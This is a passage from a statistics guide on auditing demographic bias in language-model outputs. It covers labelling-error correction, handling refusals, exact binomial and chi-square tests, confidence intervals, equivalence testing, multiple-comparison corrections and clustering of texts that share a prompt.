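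The choice of Florida explains part of the White excess. A model whose characters had the same names as Florida's voters would score 63.9 ÷ 59.3, or 1.08. Most of the excess remains after allowing for this, and the pull towards the middle suggests that the true excess is larger.

The findings on Indigenous Americans are less certain. Almost none of the generated names had more than 10% American Indian or Alaska Native bearers in the voter records, and the researchers treat this as omission of Native people. But many Native Americans have names like James and Sarah, which fractional counting assigns almost entirely to other groups, so the method would miss Native characters with such names even if a model wrote many of them. The researchers also searched for words such as "Inuit" and found very few, which is better evidence of omission.

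#### Who helps and who needs help

For the prompts with unequal roles, the researchers divided a group's share of the subordinate roles by its share of the dominant ones. They could calculate this subordination ratio without census figures because both shares come from the models' output. In the school stories, the struggling student was named Maria 13,580 times and the star student 364 times. Sarah was the star student about twice as often as the struggling one. In one story by Claude 2.0, John tutors Maria in Spanish, although Spanish is her native language.

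Some of the reported ratios are too large to take literally. Claude made Juan a struggling student 1,380 times and a star once, so two more stories with Juan as the star would have cut the ratio from 1,380 to 460. The direction is not in doubt, however. Characters from racial minorities were more often subordinate in 104 of 120 combinations of model, setting, race and gender, compared with 1 of 30 for White characters.

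### Correcting for labelling errors

Suppose 300 of 10,000 generated profiles (3%) describe members of some group, and a labelling program mislabels 3% of the members and 3% of everyone else. It correctly labels 291 of the 300 members, but it also labels 291 of the other 9,700 people as members. The group's apparent share is therefore 582 of 10,000, or 5.8%, almost double its true share.

Two rates describe the program. Its sensitivity is the proportion of the group's members it labels correctly, and its specificity is the proportion of everyone else it correctly leaves out. Both are 97% here. The general formula is:

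observed share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

In the example, 0.97 × 0.03 + 0.03 × 0.97 = 0.058. Rearranging the formula recovers the true share:

true share = (observed share − (1 − specificity)) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

This gives (0.058 − 0.03) ÷ 0.94, or 3%.

The same program would correctly estimate the share of a group whose true share is 50%, because the errors in each direction cancel. But if a model made exactly 20% of its developers women, the program would put the share at 21.8%. With 10,000 profiles that gap is highly statistically significant, and the auditor would report a bias that comes entirely from the labelling.

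The accuracy figures in published audits often cannot be used directly in the formula. Shieh and colleagues report 97.0% recall for gender, which is the same as sensitivity. Their other figure, 98.0%, is precision, the proportion of the program's labels that are right. Precision depends on how common the group is. The program in the example has a precision of 97% when half the people belong to the group, but only 50% when 3% do.

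In the texts from most of the models that Shieh and colleagues tested, fewer than 0.5% of characters were classified as non-binary. If the program mislabelled even one in 200 of the other characters as non-binary, those mistakes could account for the whole count, and non-binary characters would be even rarer than reported.

The two rates used in the correction are estimated from a hand-checked sample, so the corrected share is less certain than the observed one. It can even be negative. For example, an observed share of 2% with a specificity of 97% gives about −1%, which means the specificity estimate is too low or the group is nearly absent.

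For a rare group, reading the labelled profiles is often better than correcting the count with algebra. In the example, a person who read the 582 profiles labelled as members would remove the 291 false ones and get 2.9%, missing only the nine members that the program overlooked. Reading a random sample of the remaining profiles would show whether the program had overlooked many more.

### Refusals, unclear cases and multiple labels

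The auditor should decide how to handle texts that are hard to classify, such as refusals, before counting, because each rule can change the result. Suppose women make up 20% of software developers in the workforce, and 1,000 requests for a description of a software developer produce 160 women, 640 men and 200 refusals. Women are 20% of the 800 people described, which matches the workforce share. If the auditor keeps the refusals in the denominator, the share of women falls to 16%, and a binomial test against 20% would show a statistically significant shortage of women.

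Workforce statistics count only people, so the auditor should exclude from the denominator any refusals, answers that describe nobody, and answers that break off too early to classify. The auditor should still report how many there were. If the model had answered all 1,000 requests, women could have been anywhere from 16% to 36% of the developers. Sending replacement requests until there are 1,000 usable profiles does not remove this uncertainty, because the replacements come only from requests that the model answers.

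When the prompt names the group, the refusal rate may itself be a finding. A model that refuses 30% of requests to describe one group and 2% for another treats the two groups differently, regardless of what the completed profiles contain.

Unclear cases are harder because the text does describe someone. In an extreme example, more than half of the animal stories in *Neutrality Bites*, the animal's gender is never stated. The study's baseline comes from 1,327 people, mostly recruited from the readers of an online magazine, who completed almost the same story.

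| Writer | Female, of all stories | Female, of stories with a gender |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 | 3.2% | 22% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.8% | 10% |
| GPT-4o | 2.8% | 7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 1.8% | 3% |
| People | 13.4% | 25% |

Claude has the highest share of female characters among the models in the first column, but in the second, OLMo 3 has more than twice Claude's share and is close to the human writers. The first column measures how often a child would meet a female character, while the second measures how often a model chooses a female character when it specifies a gender. Only the second can be compared with a reference that divides everyone into men and women. Reporting both shares and the number of unclear texts lets readers see how much the results depend on the rule for counting unclear texts.

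Characters with more than one label should be counted the way the reference table counts people. A character described as Black and Hispanic counts in both groups when the comparison is with the Bureau of Labor Statistics table, but only once, usually as Hispanic, when the table's groups do not overlap. Assigning half a count to each group matches neither table.

When a story has several people, the auditor can count only the main character or count everyone. If the auditor counts everyone, n must be the number of people, not the number of stories. The binomial test would also wrongly treat characters whom the model wrote to fit each other, such as a husband and wife, as independent draws.

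## Calculating the test and the size of the gap

After labelling the texts, the auditor counts the total, n, and the number that describe members of the group, k. In the running example, 16 of 50 profiles describe women, and the auditor chose the workforce share of 20% as the reference proportion in advance. The binomial test assumes that the profiles are independent and that each has the same chance of describing a woman. Texts that share a prompt or a name may violate these assumptions, in which case the calculation needs an adjustment.

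### The binomial formula

If the model's true rate is p0, the probability of exactly k women in n profiles is:

P(k) = C(n, k) × p0^k × (1 − p0)^(n − k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the n profiles describe women. The rest of the formula is the probability of each arrangement. For 16 women in 50 profiles, there are about 4.9 trillion arrangements, and each has a probability of 0.2^16 × 0.8^34, or about 3.3 in a quadrillion. Multiplying the two gives 0.0164.

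To get a p-value, the auditor adds the probabilities of all the counts at least as extreme as the observed one. The probability of the observed count alone is not enough, because any exact count is fairly improbable. Even 10 women, the most likely result, has a probability of only 0.14.

| Women in 50 profiles | Probability if the true rate is 20% |
|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | 0.0057 |
| 4 | 0.0128 |
| 5 | 0.0295 |
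| 6 to 14 | 0.8913 |
| 15 | 0.0299 |
| 16 | 0.0164 |
| 17 or more | 0.0144 |

The last two rows add up to 0.0308, the probability of 16 or more women. This is a one-sided p-value, which is appropriate only if the auditor decided in advance to test for too many women and ignore a shortage. Most auditors care about both directions, so they also have to count equally extreme results on the low side.

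### Why software can disagree at the 5% line

Statisticians have more than one rule for deciding which low counts are as extreme as 16. One rule, which programmers call "minlike", adds the probabilities of all counts that are no more probable than the observed one. Four women has a probability of 0.0128, below the 0.0164 for 16 women, so the rule includes counts of 0 to 4 but excludes 5, which has a probability of 0.0295. The low counts add 0.0185 to the p-value, bringing it to 0.049.

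The other common rule, called "central", doubles the smaller tail probability, which gives 2 × 0.0308 = 0.062. A count of 16 women is therefore statistically significant under one rule but not the other.

The rules differ when the reference is 20% because the distribution is lopsided, with a longer tail on the high side. Fay (2010) explains in *Two-sided Exact Tests and Matching Confidence Intervals for Discrete Data* that they always agree when the reference is 50%, where the two tails mirror each other. Audits against parity therefore avoid the problem. For example, Su and colleagues doubled the tail in their tests of urban spaces, but the minlike rule would have given the same p-values.

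Statistical programs follow different rules. SAS doubles the tail for its exact test, according to its manual, *The FREQ Procedure*. R has long used minlike. On 20 June 2026 the R Project (2026) announced that its binomial test could optionally use the central rule. The development version of the help page, the R Project's *Exact Binomial Test* (2026), lists minlike as the default but says the default is intended to change to central. After that change, the code that now returns 0.049 for the example would return 0.062. The documentation for SciPy's *binomtest*, a Python function, does not state a rule. An auditor can find out which rule it uses by entering 16, 50 and 0.2 and checking the result.

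Some programs also offer an approximation, the z-test, which replaces the binomial distribution with a normal curve:

z = (0.32 − 0.20) ÷ √(0.20 × 0.80 ÷ 50) = 2.12

A continuity correction allows for the fact that counts come in whole numbers while the normal curve is smooth. Together these methods give four p-values for the same data:

| Method | p-value for 16 of 50 against 20% |
|---|---|
| z-test | 0.034 |
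| Exact test, minlike | 0.049 |
| z-test with continuity correction | 0.052 |
| Exact test, central | 0.062 |

SAS reports the z-test by default and adds the exact test on request, so a single run can report both 0.034 and 0.062. All of these figures are correct. The evidence for a gap is modest in every row, and an auditor should describe it that way rather than rely on whether the chosen program's p-value falls below 5%. The central rule is the more cautious choice here. The audit plan should name the chosen rule, the software and its version.

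Leaving out the reference proportion is a more damaging error. R, SAS and SciPy all use 50% unless the user enters another figure. An auditor who forgets to enter the workforce share of 0.2 gets a p-value of 0.015 for a test against parity. The auditor may then report a significant gap from the workforce without noticing that the program compared the count with 25 women instead of 10.

### Intervals around the observed proportion

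One way to build a confidence interval is to run the test against every possible reference proportion from 0% to 100% and keep those it does not reject. Each version of the test therefore produces its own interval.

Reversing the z-test gives the Wilson interval, also called the score interval. With s as the observed proportion and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its limits are:

(s + z²/2n ± z × √(s(1 − s)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

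For 16 of 50, the interval is 33.3% plus or minus 12.5 points, or 20.8% to 45.8%. The centre is slightly above the observed 32% because the formula pulls estimates from small samples towards 50%. *Confidence intervals*, in the statistics handbook from NIST, the American standards agency, notes that the lower limit cannot be negative.

Inverting the exact test with the doubled tail gives the Clopper–Pearson interval. Its lower limit is the rate at which the probability of 16 or more women is 2.5%, and its upper limit is the rate at which the probability of 16 or fewer is 2.5%. The interval runs from 19.5% to 46.7%, which just includes the workforce share.

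| Interval | 16 of 50 | Includes 20%? |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook (Wald) | 19.1% to 44.9% | Yes |
| Wilson | 20.8% to 45.8% | No |
| Agresti–Coull | 20.8% to 45.9% | No |
| Clopper–Pearson | 19.5% to 46.7% | Yes |

Clopper–Pearson and Wilson intervals differ in how often they contain the true rate. A 95% interval should contain it in 95% of repeated samples, but counts are whole numbers, so no simple method can achieve exactly 95% for every true rate. Clopper–Pearson intervals contain the true rate at least 95% of the time, whatever that rate is, and usually more often. Wilson intervals stay close to 95% on average but can fall below it at some rates. In a comparison by the software company Minitab, Clopper–Pearson intervals for samples of 50 contained the true rate 96.9% of the time, averaged over all possible rates.

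The textbook interval, which adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, contained the true rate only 90.1% of the time in the same comparison. A larger sample does not always improve this. In *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001) calculated that when the true rate is 20%, the interval contains it 94.6% of the time for samples of 30 but only 92.8% for samples of 98. For samples of up to 40, they recommend the Wilson interval or a similar Bayesian interval named after Jeffreys. For larger samples, where the good methods give nearly the same results, they favour the Agresti–Coull interval because it is simple. It adds two women and two men to the counts, then applies the textbook formula.

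Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, reached a similar conclusion for tests of language models. They simulated 80,000 evaluations with 3 to 100 questions each and found that the textbook interval was too narrow. It also shrinks to zero width when every answer is the same, which happens often in demographic audits. If none of 50 profiles describes a woman, the textbook interval runs from 0% to 0%, which implies certainty that the model would never write one. The Wilson interval runs from 0% to 7.1%.

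Bowyer and colleagues recommend either the Wilson interval or a Bayesian calculation, which starts from a stated belief about the true rate and updates it with the data. If the starting belief is that every rate from 0% to 100% is equally likely, the example gives a 98% probability that the model's rate is above 20%. Many readers want a p-value to give this kind of probability, but it doesn't. The result depends on the starting belief, though, and treating all rates as equally likely is doubtful for models that so often give nearly everyone in an occupation the same gender.

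An auditor should report a p-value and an interval that come from the same method. For the example, R's default output pairs the minlike p-value of 0.049 with the Clopper–Pearson interval, so the difference from 20% is significant even though the interval contains 20%. Fay ran into this contradiction while helping to design a drug safety study. In a hypothetical result for that study, 2 of 17,877 people had a serious reaction under the old treatment and 10 of 20,000 under the new one. R gave a p-value of 0.042, but its interval for the ratio of the two rates ran from 0.024 to 1.050, which includes 1, meaning no difference.

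For the developers, the central p-value of 0.062 matches the Clopper–Pearson interval, and the z-test's p-value of 0.034 matches the Wilson interval. The minlike p-value has its own interval, which starts at about 20.1%. Fisher's exact test, used to compare two groups of generated profiles, has the same mismatch between p-value and interval. The R Project extended the central option to it on 2 July 2026.

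### Whether the gap is large enough to matter

Suppose that 22% of a model's developers are women, 2 points above the workforce share. The table gives the result for two sample sizes.

| Profiles | Women | p-value (z-test) | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 110 | 0.26 | 18.6% to 25.8% |
| 10,000 | 2,200 | 0.0000006 | 21.2% to 22.8% |

The first result gives little evidence of a gap and the second gives very strong evidence, but the same model may have produced both. The larger sample shows beyond reasonable doubt that the gap is real, but also that it is small, since even the upper limit is less than 3 points above the workforce share.

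The auditor should report the size of the gap both in percentage points and as a ratio. In the running example, the gap is 12 points and the ratio is 1.6. The Wilson limits put the gap between 1 and 26 points and the ratio between 1.04 and 2.3, so a sample of 50 profiles is too small to distinguish a trivial excess from a doubling.

The difference in percentage points and the ratio can each mislead when reported alone. A rise from 20% to 22% and a rise from 1% to 3% are both 2 points, but the second triples the group's share. The ratio depends on which group the auditor chooses. In the same 50 profiles, women appear at 1.6 times their workforce share and men at 0.85 times theirs.

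Su and colleagues measured strength with an index based on entropy. It is 0 when a model names men and women equally often and 1 when it always names the same gender. For each urban space, they calculated:

index = 1 + p × log2(p) + (1 − p) × log2(1 − p)

Here p is the share of answers that name men. In a sample of 30, a split of 21 to 9 is just statistically significant but scores only 0.12, a weak preference. The index is suitable only when the reference is 50%. A model that named men in 80% of answers, matching the developer workforce, would score 0.28, and so would one that named men in 20%. The researchers also warn that GPT-4's scores may be unreliable for some spaces, partly because it declined to answer about a quarter of the prompts.

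Before generating any texts, the auditor should decide how large a gap would matter. In a set of 20 teaching cases, a gap of 5 percentage points means one character more or fewer, which may be a sensible limit. For a group that makes up 1.6% of the population, the same limit would miss even the group's complete absence, a gap of only 1.6 points. A limit set as a ratio, such as half or double the reference proportion, works better there.

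With a limit of 5 points, the auditor of the developer profiles would accept a true rate between 15% and 25%. The Wilson interval of 20.8% to 45.8% lies only partly inside that range. The auditor may have found a gap, but needs more profiles to show whether it is large enough to matter.

### How many texts to generate

The chosen limit also determines the sample size. An auditor wants a good chance of a significant result if the model's true rate, p1, differs from the reference by that much. This chance is the power of the test, and researchers commonly aim for 80%. NIST's *Sample sizes required* gives a formula that engineers use to check the share of defective products. For a two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power, it becomes:

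n = ((1.96 × √(p0(1 − p0)) + 0.84 × √(p1(1 − p1))) ÷ (p1 − p0))²

For a true rate of 25% and a reference of 20%, the two terms in the numerator are 0.784 and 0.364. Dividing their sum by the gap of 0.05 gives about 23, and squaring the unrounded result gives 528 texts. NIST also gives a continuity correction that adds 1 divided by the gap, or 20 texts, for a total of 548.

| True rate to detect, against 20% | Texts needed | With the correction |
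|---|---|---|
| 22% | 3,208 | 3,258 |
| 25% | 528 | 548 |
| 30% | 137 | 147 |
| 40% | 36 | 41 |

Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of texts needed to detect it. The number also depends slightly on the gap's direction. Detecting a rate of 15% takes 471 texts before the correction, fewer than detecting 25%, because counts vary less at lower rates.

The running example was badly underpowered for small gaps. If the model's true rate were 25%, a sample of 50 profiles would give a significant result only about one time in six. If the true rate were 32%, the share observed, the chance would be a little more than half. An auditor who repeated the study with another 50 profiles could easily get a non-significant result from an unchanged model.

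### Showing that a model matches the reference

A non-significant result does not show that the model matches the workforce. Suppose the auditor finds 12 women in 50 profiles, when the workforce share of 20% would give 10. The difference is well within chance, but the Wilson interval runs from 14% to 37%, which is nearly twice the workforce share. The data fit a true rate of 28% about as well as they fit 20%. Small samples often produce non-significant results even when the model's true rate differs from the workforce share, so treating such a result as a match would make an audit easier to pass with fewer texts.

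An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. Its null hypothesis is that the true rate is outside the acceptable range, so the auditor needs evidence to conclude that the model is close enough. SAS uses two one-sided tests, one for each end of the range, and takes the larger p-value.

Suppose the auditor accepts a share of women between 15% and 25% and finds 105 women in 500 profiles, or 21%. The standard error of that 21% is 1.82 percentage points.

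1. The auditor tests whether the true rate could be 15% or lower. The observed share is 3.3 standard errors above 15%, which gives a p-value of 0.0005.

2. The auditor tests whether it could be 25% or higher. The observed share is 2.2 standard errors below 25%, which gives a p-value of 0.014.

3. The larger p-value, 0.014, is below 5%, so the auditor can conclude that the model's rate is within 5 points of the workforce share. An exact version of the calculation gives about 0.02 and the same conclusion.

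A quicker way to get the same answer is to check whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely inside the acceptable range. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each of the two tests uses the full 5%. For 105 of 500, the interval runs from 18.0% to 24.0%, so the model passes. For 12 of 50, it runs from 14% to 34%, so the model fails for lack of evidence.

A model's rate can differ significantly from the reference and still be equivalent to it within a chosen margin. If the reference is 20% women, the margin is 5 points, and the model generates 2,200 women in 10,000 profiles, its rate is certainly above the reference and certainly within the margin, so a reader needs both results.

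The conclusion depends on the equivalence range, so an auditor who picks the range after seeing the data can choose one that produces a match. The default in SAS is 20 points on either side. With a reference of 20%, that range runs from 0% to 40%, and a result of 12 women in 50 would pass. Showing equivalence within 5 points with 80% power takes roughly 550 texts if the model's true rate is exactly 20%, and many more if it is 23%.

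### More than two groups

The binomial test handles two outcomes, such as women and everyone else. To compare a full racial and ethnic breakdown with the population, auditors can use a chi-square goodness-of-fit test. The groups must not overlap and the reference shares must add up to 100%, so tables that count Hispanic workers in two columns are unsuitable.

The following reference shares and counts are invented, for 100 profiles:

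| Group | Expected | Observed | (Observed − expected)² ÷ expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 60 | 48 | 2.4 |
| Hispanic | 20 | 32 | 7.2 |
| Black | 12 | 7 | 2.1 |
| All others | 8 | 13 | 3.1 |

The last column adds up to 14.8. If the model matched the reference, this total would exceed 7.8 in 5% of samples. The 7.8 cutoff comes from the chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom, one fewer than the number of groups, because three of the counts determine the fourth. The p-value for 14.8 is about 0.002. The White and Hispanic counts are each 12 away from their expected counts, but the Hispanic gap contributes three times as much to the total because it is larger relative to its expected count.

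The chi-square distribution is an approximation, and a common rule of thumb is to use it only when every expected count is at least 5. For rarer groups, the auditor can run an exact multinomial test, which extends the binomial formula to several groups. The software lists every way to divide the profiles among the groups, calculates the probability of each under the reference shares, and adds up the probabilities that are no higher than that of the observed division. With four groups, there are 176,851 ways to divide 100 profiles and about 167 billion ways to divide 10,000, but the approximation is usually good enough for the larger sample.

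Exact tests can also differ in which divisions they count. SAS offers an exact chi-square test that adds up the probabilities of all divisions whose chi-square total is at least as large as the observed one. These may not be the least probable divisions, so the two exact tests may give slightly different results.

Neither test identifies the group responsible. An auditor could run a separate binomial test for each group, but the results would not be independent, because the shares must add up to one. With only two groups, testing 16 women against an expected 10 and 34 men against an expected 40 gives the same p-value twice, so the auditor has one finding. With four groups, the link is weaker but still strong. If the model matched the reference, the correlation between the White and Hispanic counts would be about −0.6, because each extra Hispanic character leaves one fewer place for the other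 groups. A shortage of White characters and an excess of Hispanic ones are therefore partly the same observation.

Separate tests for each group are still useful after a significant multinomial test. Companion functions to R's *binom_test* run them and adjust the p-values for the number of comparisons. They compare each group with an equal share unless the auditor enters other figures, so the warning about defaults applies again. In the invented example, the doubled-tail p-values are 0.006 for Hispanic characters, 0.02 for White characters and more than 0.1 for the other two groups. After adjustment with Holm's method, the default, only the Hispanic excess remains significant.

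### Correcting for many tests

An audit of 41 occupations at the 5% level would produce about two significant results even if the model matched the workforce in every occupation. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false positive is about 88%. Auditors can lower this chance with a correction, but the three most common corrections can lead to quite different findings.

Suppose an auditor tests six occupations, each with its own set of texts, and sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. Using invented p-values, the table shows the cutoff for each one under each method and whether the method counts the result as significant.

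| Occupation | p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini–Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | 0.003 | 0.0083, yes | 0.0083, yes | 0.0083, yes |
| Nurse | 0.009 | 0.0083, no | 0.0100, yes | 0.0167, yes |
| Chef | 0.018 | 0.0083, no | 0.0125, no | 0.0250, yes |
| Pilot | 0.030 | 0.0083, no | 0.0167, no | 0.0333, yes |
| Teacher | 0.046 | 0.0083, no | 0.0250, no | 0.0417, no |
| Clerk | 0.400 | 0.0083, no | 0.0500, no | 0.0500, no |

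Without a correction, five of the six occupations would be significant.

- Bonferroni divides 5% by the number of tests and applies the result to all of them. Only the engineers remain.
- Holm starts with the smallest p-value and divides 5% by six, then by five for the next one, and so on. It stops at the first failure, which here is the chefs, and rejects nothing after that. The engineers and nurses remain.
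- Benjamini–Hochberg multiplies 5% by a p-value's position in the list and divides by the number of tests. It finds the last p-value that is below its cutoff, here the pilots, and counts that result and every one above it as significant. Four occupations remain.

Bonferroni and Holm both keep the chance of even one false alarm at or below 5%. Holm never finds fewer gaps than Bonferroni, so Bonferroni's only advantage is simplicity. Benjamini–Hochberg instead controls the false discovery rate, which is the expected proportion of false alarms among the significant results. An auditor who reports 40 gaps at a 5% rate should expect about two of them to be false.

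Holm suits a short list of tests in which each result could be reported as a main finding, while Benjamini–Hochberg suits a broad search for occupations that deserve a closer look. The usual guarantee for Benjamini–Hochberg assumes that the tests are independent or tend to err in the same direction, but Holm doesn't need this assumption. Benjamini–Hochberg is therefore a poor fit for racial shares within one set of texts, where too many of one group means too few of another.

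Whatever the correction method, the number of tests has to include every comparison the auditor made, including those against a second reference and those left out of the published table. Correction also raises the number of texts required. To detect a 25% share in the generated text against a 20% reference in each of 41 occupations, the auditor would need about 1,100 texts per occupation with a Bonferroni correction, instead of 530 without one.

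Su and colleagues applied Benjamini–Hochberg to the 62 urban spaces in each model with a strict false discovery rate of 1%. At that rate, a split of 23 to 7 can count as significant, but a split of 22 to 8 never can, because its p-value of 0.016 is above every possible cutoff. Fewer than one of Phi-3's 62 significant results should be a false alarm.

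## Dependent outputs and uncertain reference figures

The binomial test gives a correct p-value only if three assumptions hold. The texts must be independent, so that knowing the gender in one profile does not help predict the gender in the next. Every text must have the same chance of showing the group. The auditor must also know the reference proportion exactly. These assumptions apply to the exact test as well as the z-test, because "exact" means only that the p-value is calculated without a normal approximation.

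### Repeated samples from one prompt

The first two assumptions are easiest to meet when an auditor sends one fixed prompt to one model many times, each time in a new conversation. Every text is then drawn from the same probabilities and doesn't depend on the earlier ones. *When prompt perturbations break your A/B test* (Helm and Priebe, 2026) treats repeated queries of this kind as independent draws. The 50 developer profiles in the running example meet both assumptions.

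The rate must also stay the same while the auditor collects the texts. Companies sometimes update a model without notice, a problem that *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), a guide to psychological research with language models, calls version drift. Comparing the first half of the texts with the second half is an easy way to check for a change.

With 10,000 profiles generated from one prompt, the auditor can estimate a rate of 20% to within about 0.8 percentage points, but the estimate applies only to that wording, model and settings.

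*From Prompts to Constructs* objects to analysing 1,000 texts from one model as if they came from 1,000 independent participants. This is a good objection to studies that use a model in place of people, as an example in *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* (2025) shows. With six or fewer simulated answers, the interval was too wide to be useful, and with 18 or more it was so narrow that it missed the human figure. Extra answers brought the estimate closer to the model's own rate, which differed from the population's. In a demographic audit, however, the auditor wants to know the model's own rate.

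### Texts that share a prompt or a name

Many audits pool texts from different prompts. In an invented example, an auditor requests five profiles for each of 100 names, all for people from one ethnic group. Of the 500 people described, 125 (25%) have no religion, compared with 20% in a survey of the group. If the texts were independent, the z-test would give z = 0.05 ÷ √(0.20 × 0.80 ÷ 500) = 2.8 and a p-value of 0.005.

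But the five profiles for one name form a cluster and tend to resemble each other. If the model describes a Catholic in one profile for a name, it will probably do so again in another. The intra-cluster correlation, ρ (rho), measures this resemblance. It is 0 when texts that share a name are no more alike than other texts, and 1 when they always agree. Suppose 20% of all profiles have no religion and ρ is 0.8. The next profile for a name then has an 84% chance of having no religion if the previous one had none, but only a 4% chance if the previous one had a religion.

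The design effect measures how much this resemblance inflates the variance of the observed share:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of texts in each cluster. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of models' cultural values, credits the formula to the survey statistician Kish. With five texts per name and a ρ of 0.8, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.8, or 4.2, so the 500 texts are equivalent to about 119 independent ones (500 ÷ 4.2). The z-value falls from 2.8 to about 1.4 (2.8 ÷ √4.2), and the p-value rises to 0.17, so the gap is no longer significant.

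The auditor can get a much larger effective sample from the same 500 texts by using more names:

| Names | Texts per name | Effective sample if ρ = 0.1 | Effective sample if ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | 500 | 500 |
| 100 | 5 | 357 | 119 |
| 25 | 20 | 172 | 31 |
| 5 | 100 | 46 | 6 |

Generating more texts for the same names adds little to the effective sample size. With 100 names and a ρ of 0.8, it cannot exceed 125 (100 ÷ 0.8), even with thousands of texts per name.

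Even a small ρ matters when clusters are large. Shieh and colleagues collected 1,000 stories per model from each of 100 prompts. If ρ were 0.05, the design effect would be about 51, so for a general claim about prompts of this kind, a model's 100,000 stories would give about as much precision as 2,000 independent ones.

ρ is also the share of the total variance that comes from differences between prompts. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates this "data noise" from "prediction noise", the variation among a model's answers to the same question. If the prompts' rates were spread evenly from 0% to 100%, ρ would be one third. A ρ of 0.8 means that most prompts have rates near one end or the other, which is plausible for models that give nearly everyone in an occupation the same gender.

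Lowering the temperature can make the problem worse. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, considers true-or-false questions whose rates are spread evenly in this way. Setting the temperature to zero removes the prediction noise but triples the variance between questions, which raises ρ from 1/3 to 1.

### When the auditor needs a correction

Whether a correction is needed depends on whether the conclusion is about only the prompts tested or the wider population of similar prompts. NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 announcement, makes the same distinction for accuracy tests, where measuring a model's performance on a fixed set of questions requires a different calculation from estimating its performance on the wider population of similar questions.

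In the earlier case, two of ten prompts produce only women and the other eight produce none, for 20% overall. Repeating the audit with the same ten prompts would give 20% again, so the binomial test overstates the uncertainty about those prompts by allowing for chance variation that does not occur. But a new set of ten similar prompts could easily give 0% or 40%. "This model overrepresents women" is usually a claim about such prompts in general, and the binomial test understates the uncertainty of that claim, however many texts the auditor collects from the original ten.

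### How large the effect is in practice

Miller recalculated the standard errors for Anthropic models on three common tests. On a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, accounting for questions that shared a passage made the standard error 3.05 times as large. The design effect is the square of this ratio, about 9, so the questions gave about as much precision as 1,000 independent ones. The ratio was 1.88 for a mathematics test that repeats each question in ten languages, and only 1.10 for another reading test.

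Helm and Priebe measured how often clustering produces false alarms. They told ten models to play shoppers with different ages, jobs and incomes, and asked whether each shopper would want a product that another customer had mentioned. They then split 50 paraphrases of a wish to buy sneakers in half and compared the answers. Both halves described the same product, so a valid test at the 5% level should have found a difference about 5% of the time.

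With 50 shoppers, the sign test, which is a binomial test with a reference of 50%, gave a false alarm in more than half of the runs for most models. In the worst settings, the false alarm rate was above 80%. These errors occurred because a paraphrase tended to shift many shoppers in the same direction, while the test treated the shoppers as independent.

Judge models, like prompts, can be a shared source of error. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) found that the usual standard errors for evaluations judged by language models were 53% to 70% smaller than the corrected ones. In safety ratings, differences among three judge models accounted for 43.8% of the variance, and prompt wording for less than 0.5%.

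An auditor who uses a language model to label characters faces a similar risk, since a model that mislabels a name will probably mislabel it in every text. Gender is usually easier to judge than safety, so the labeller's share of the error may be smaller than in safety evaluations. Still, an auditor who varies only the prompts could miss the larger source of error.

Clustering is most likely to change a conclusion when the gap is a few percentage points, and it rarely matters for extreme results. When Wang and colleagues prompted GPT-4o mini with men's names, it described 99.8% of 500 people as liberal. Even if those texts carried only as much information as 50 independent ones, the share would still be far above any realistic survey figure.

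### Remedies for clustering

The simplest remedy is to generate one text per prompt. If the auditor draws the prompts at random from a wider set, every text has the same overall chance of showing the group, even though the rate varies by prompt, and the binomial test needs no correction. Le Jeune and colleagues sent each prompt to each model once, which gave 2,844 stories per model in each language. But their prompts combined 79 character traits with 36 situations, so 79 stories shared each situation and may have resembled each other.

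With this design, the auditor cannot tell an unusual prompt from an unlucky draw. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) warns that sampling a single text per prompt mixes the two and can make wording seem more important than it is. A good compromise is to estimate ρ from a small pilot with several texts per prompt, then use most of the budget for new prompts. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) similarly advises researchers to base sample sizes on independent units, such as distinct prompts.

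Helm and Priebe also found that adding new wordings of a question helped more than repeating the same ones. With 50 shoppers, asking 20 paraphrases five times each, rather than five paraphrases 20 times each, raised the chance of detecting a difference between sneakers and boots from 16% to 67% for one Mistral model.

The test averages the answers for each paraphrase, then randomly swaps the two product labels within each paraphrase to see what chance alone would produce. It kept false alarms near 5%. But five paraphrases allow only 32 ways to swap the labels, so an exact version of the test cannot give a p-value below 0.06. Part of the gain from using 20 paraphrases may come from avoiding this limit.

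The swapping test works for comparing two groups under the same prompts. It cannot be applied directly to a reference of 20%, because a prompt's rate can be 80 points above that reference but only 20 points below it.

#### Correcting clustered texts after collection

If the texts already exist, the auditor can average them within each cluster and analyse the averages. For the 100 names, this means calculating a rate for each name and dividing the standard deviation of the rates by √100 to get the standard error. The spread of the averages already reflects the actual correlation within clusters, so the method loses little information when the clusters are about the same size. *Please Reach Out* (2026), a study of whether models refer people to mental health services, used this method to reduce its data to 42 averages, one per symptom. It calls the method conservative on the grounds that the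 method assumes a correlation of 1 within each group, but that description is too pessimistic.

Resampling whole clusters gives a similar answer and also works for ratios and other statistics:

1. Draw 100 names at random from the original 100, allowing repeats.

2. Keep all five texts for each name drawn, and calculate the share with no religion.

3. Repeat this thousands of times and take the middle 95% of the shares as the confidence interval.

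The Python library *evalci* (2026) includes this procedure. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) also uses it, resampling whole questions because paraphrases of the same question are not independent.

A cluster-robust standard error can be computed without resampling, by taking the ordinary variance and adding a term for every pair of texts in the same cluster. The term is positive if both texts are on the same side of the overall average and negative if they are on opposite sides. When texts in the same cluster tend to be alike, the positive terms outweigh the negative ones and the standard error grows.

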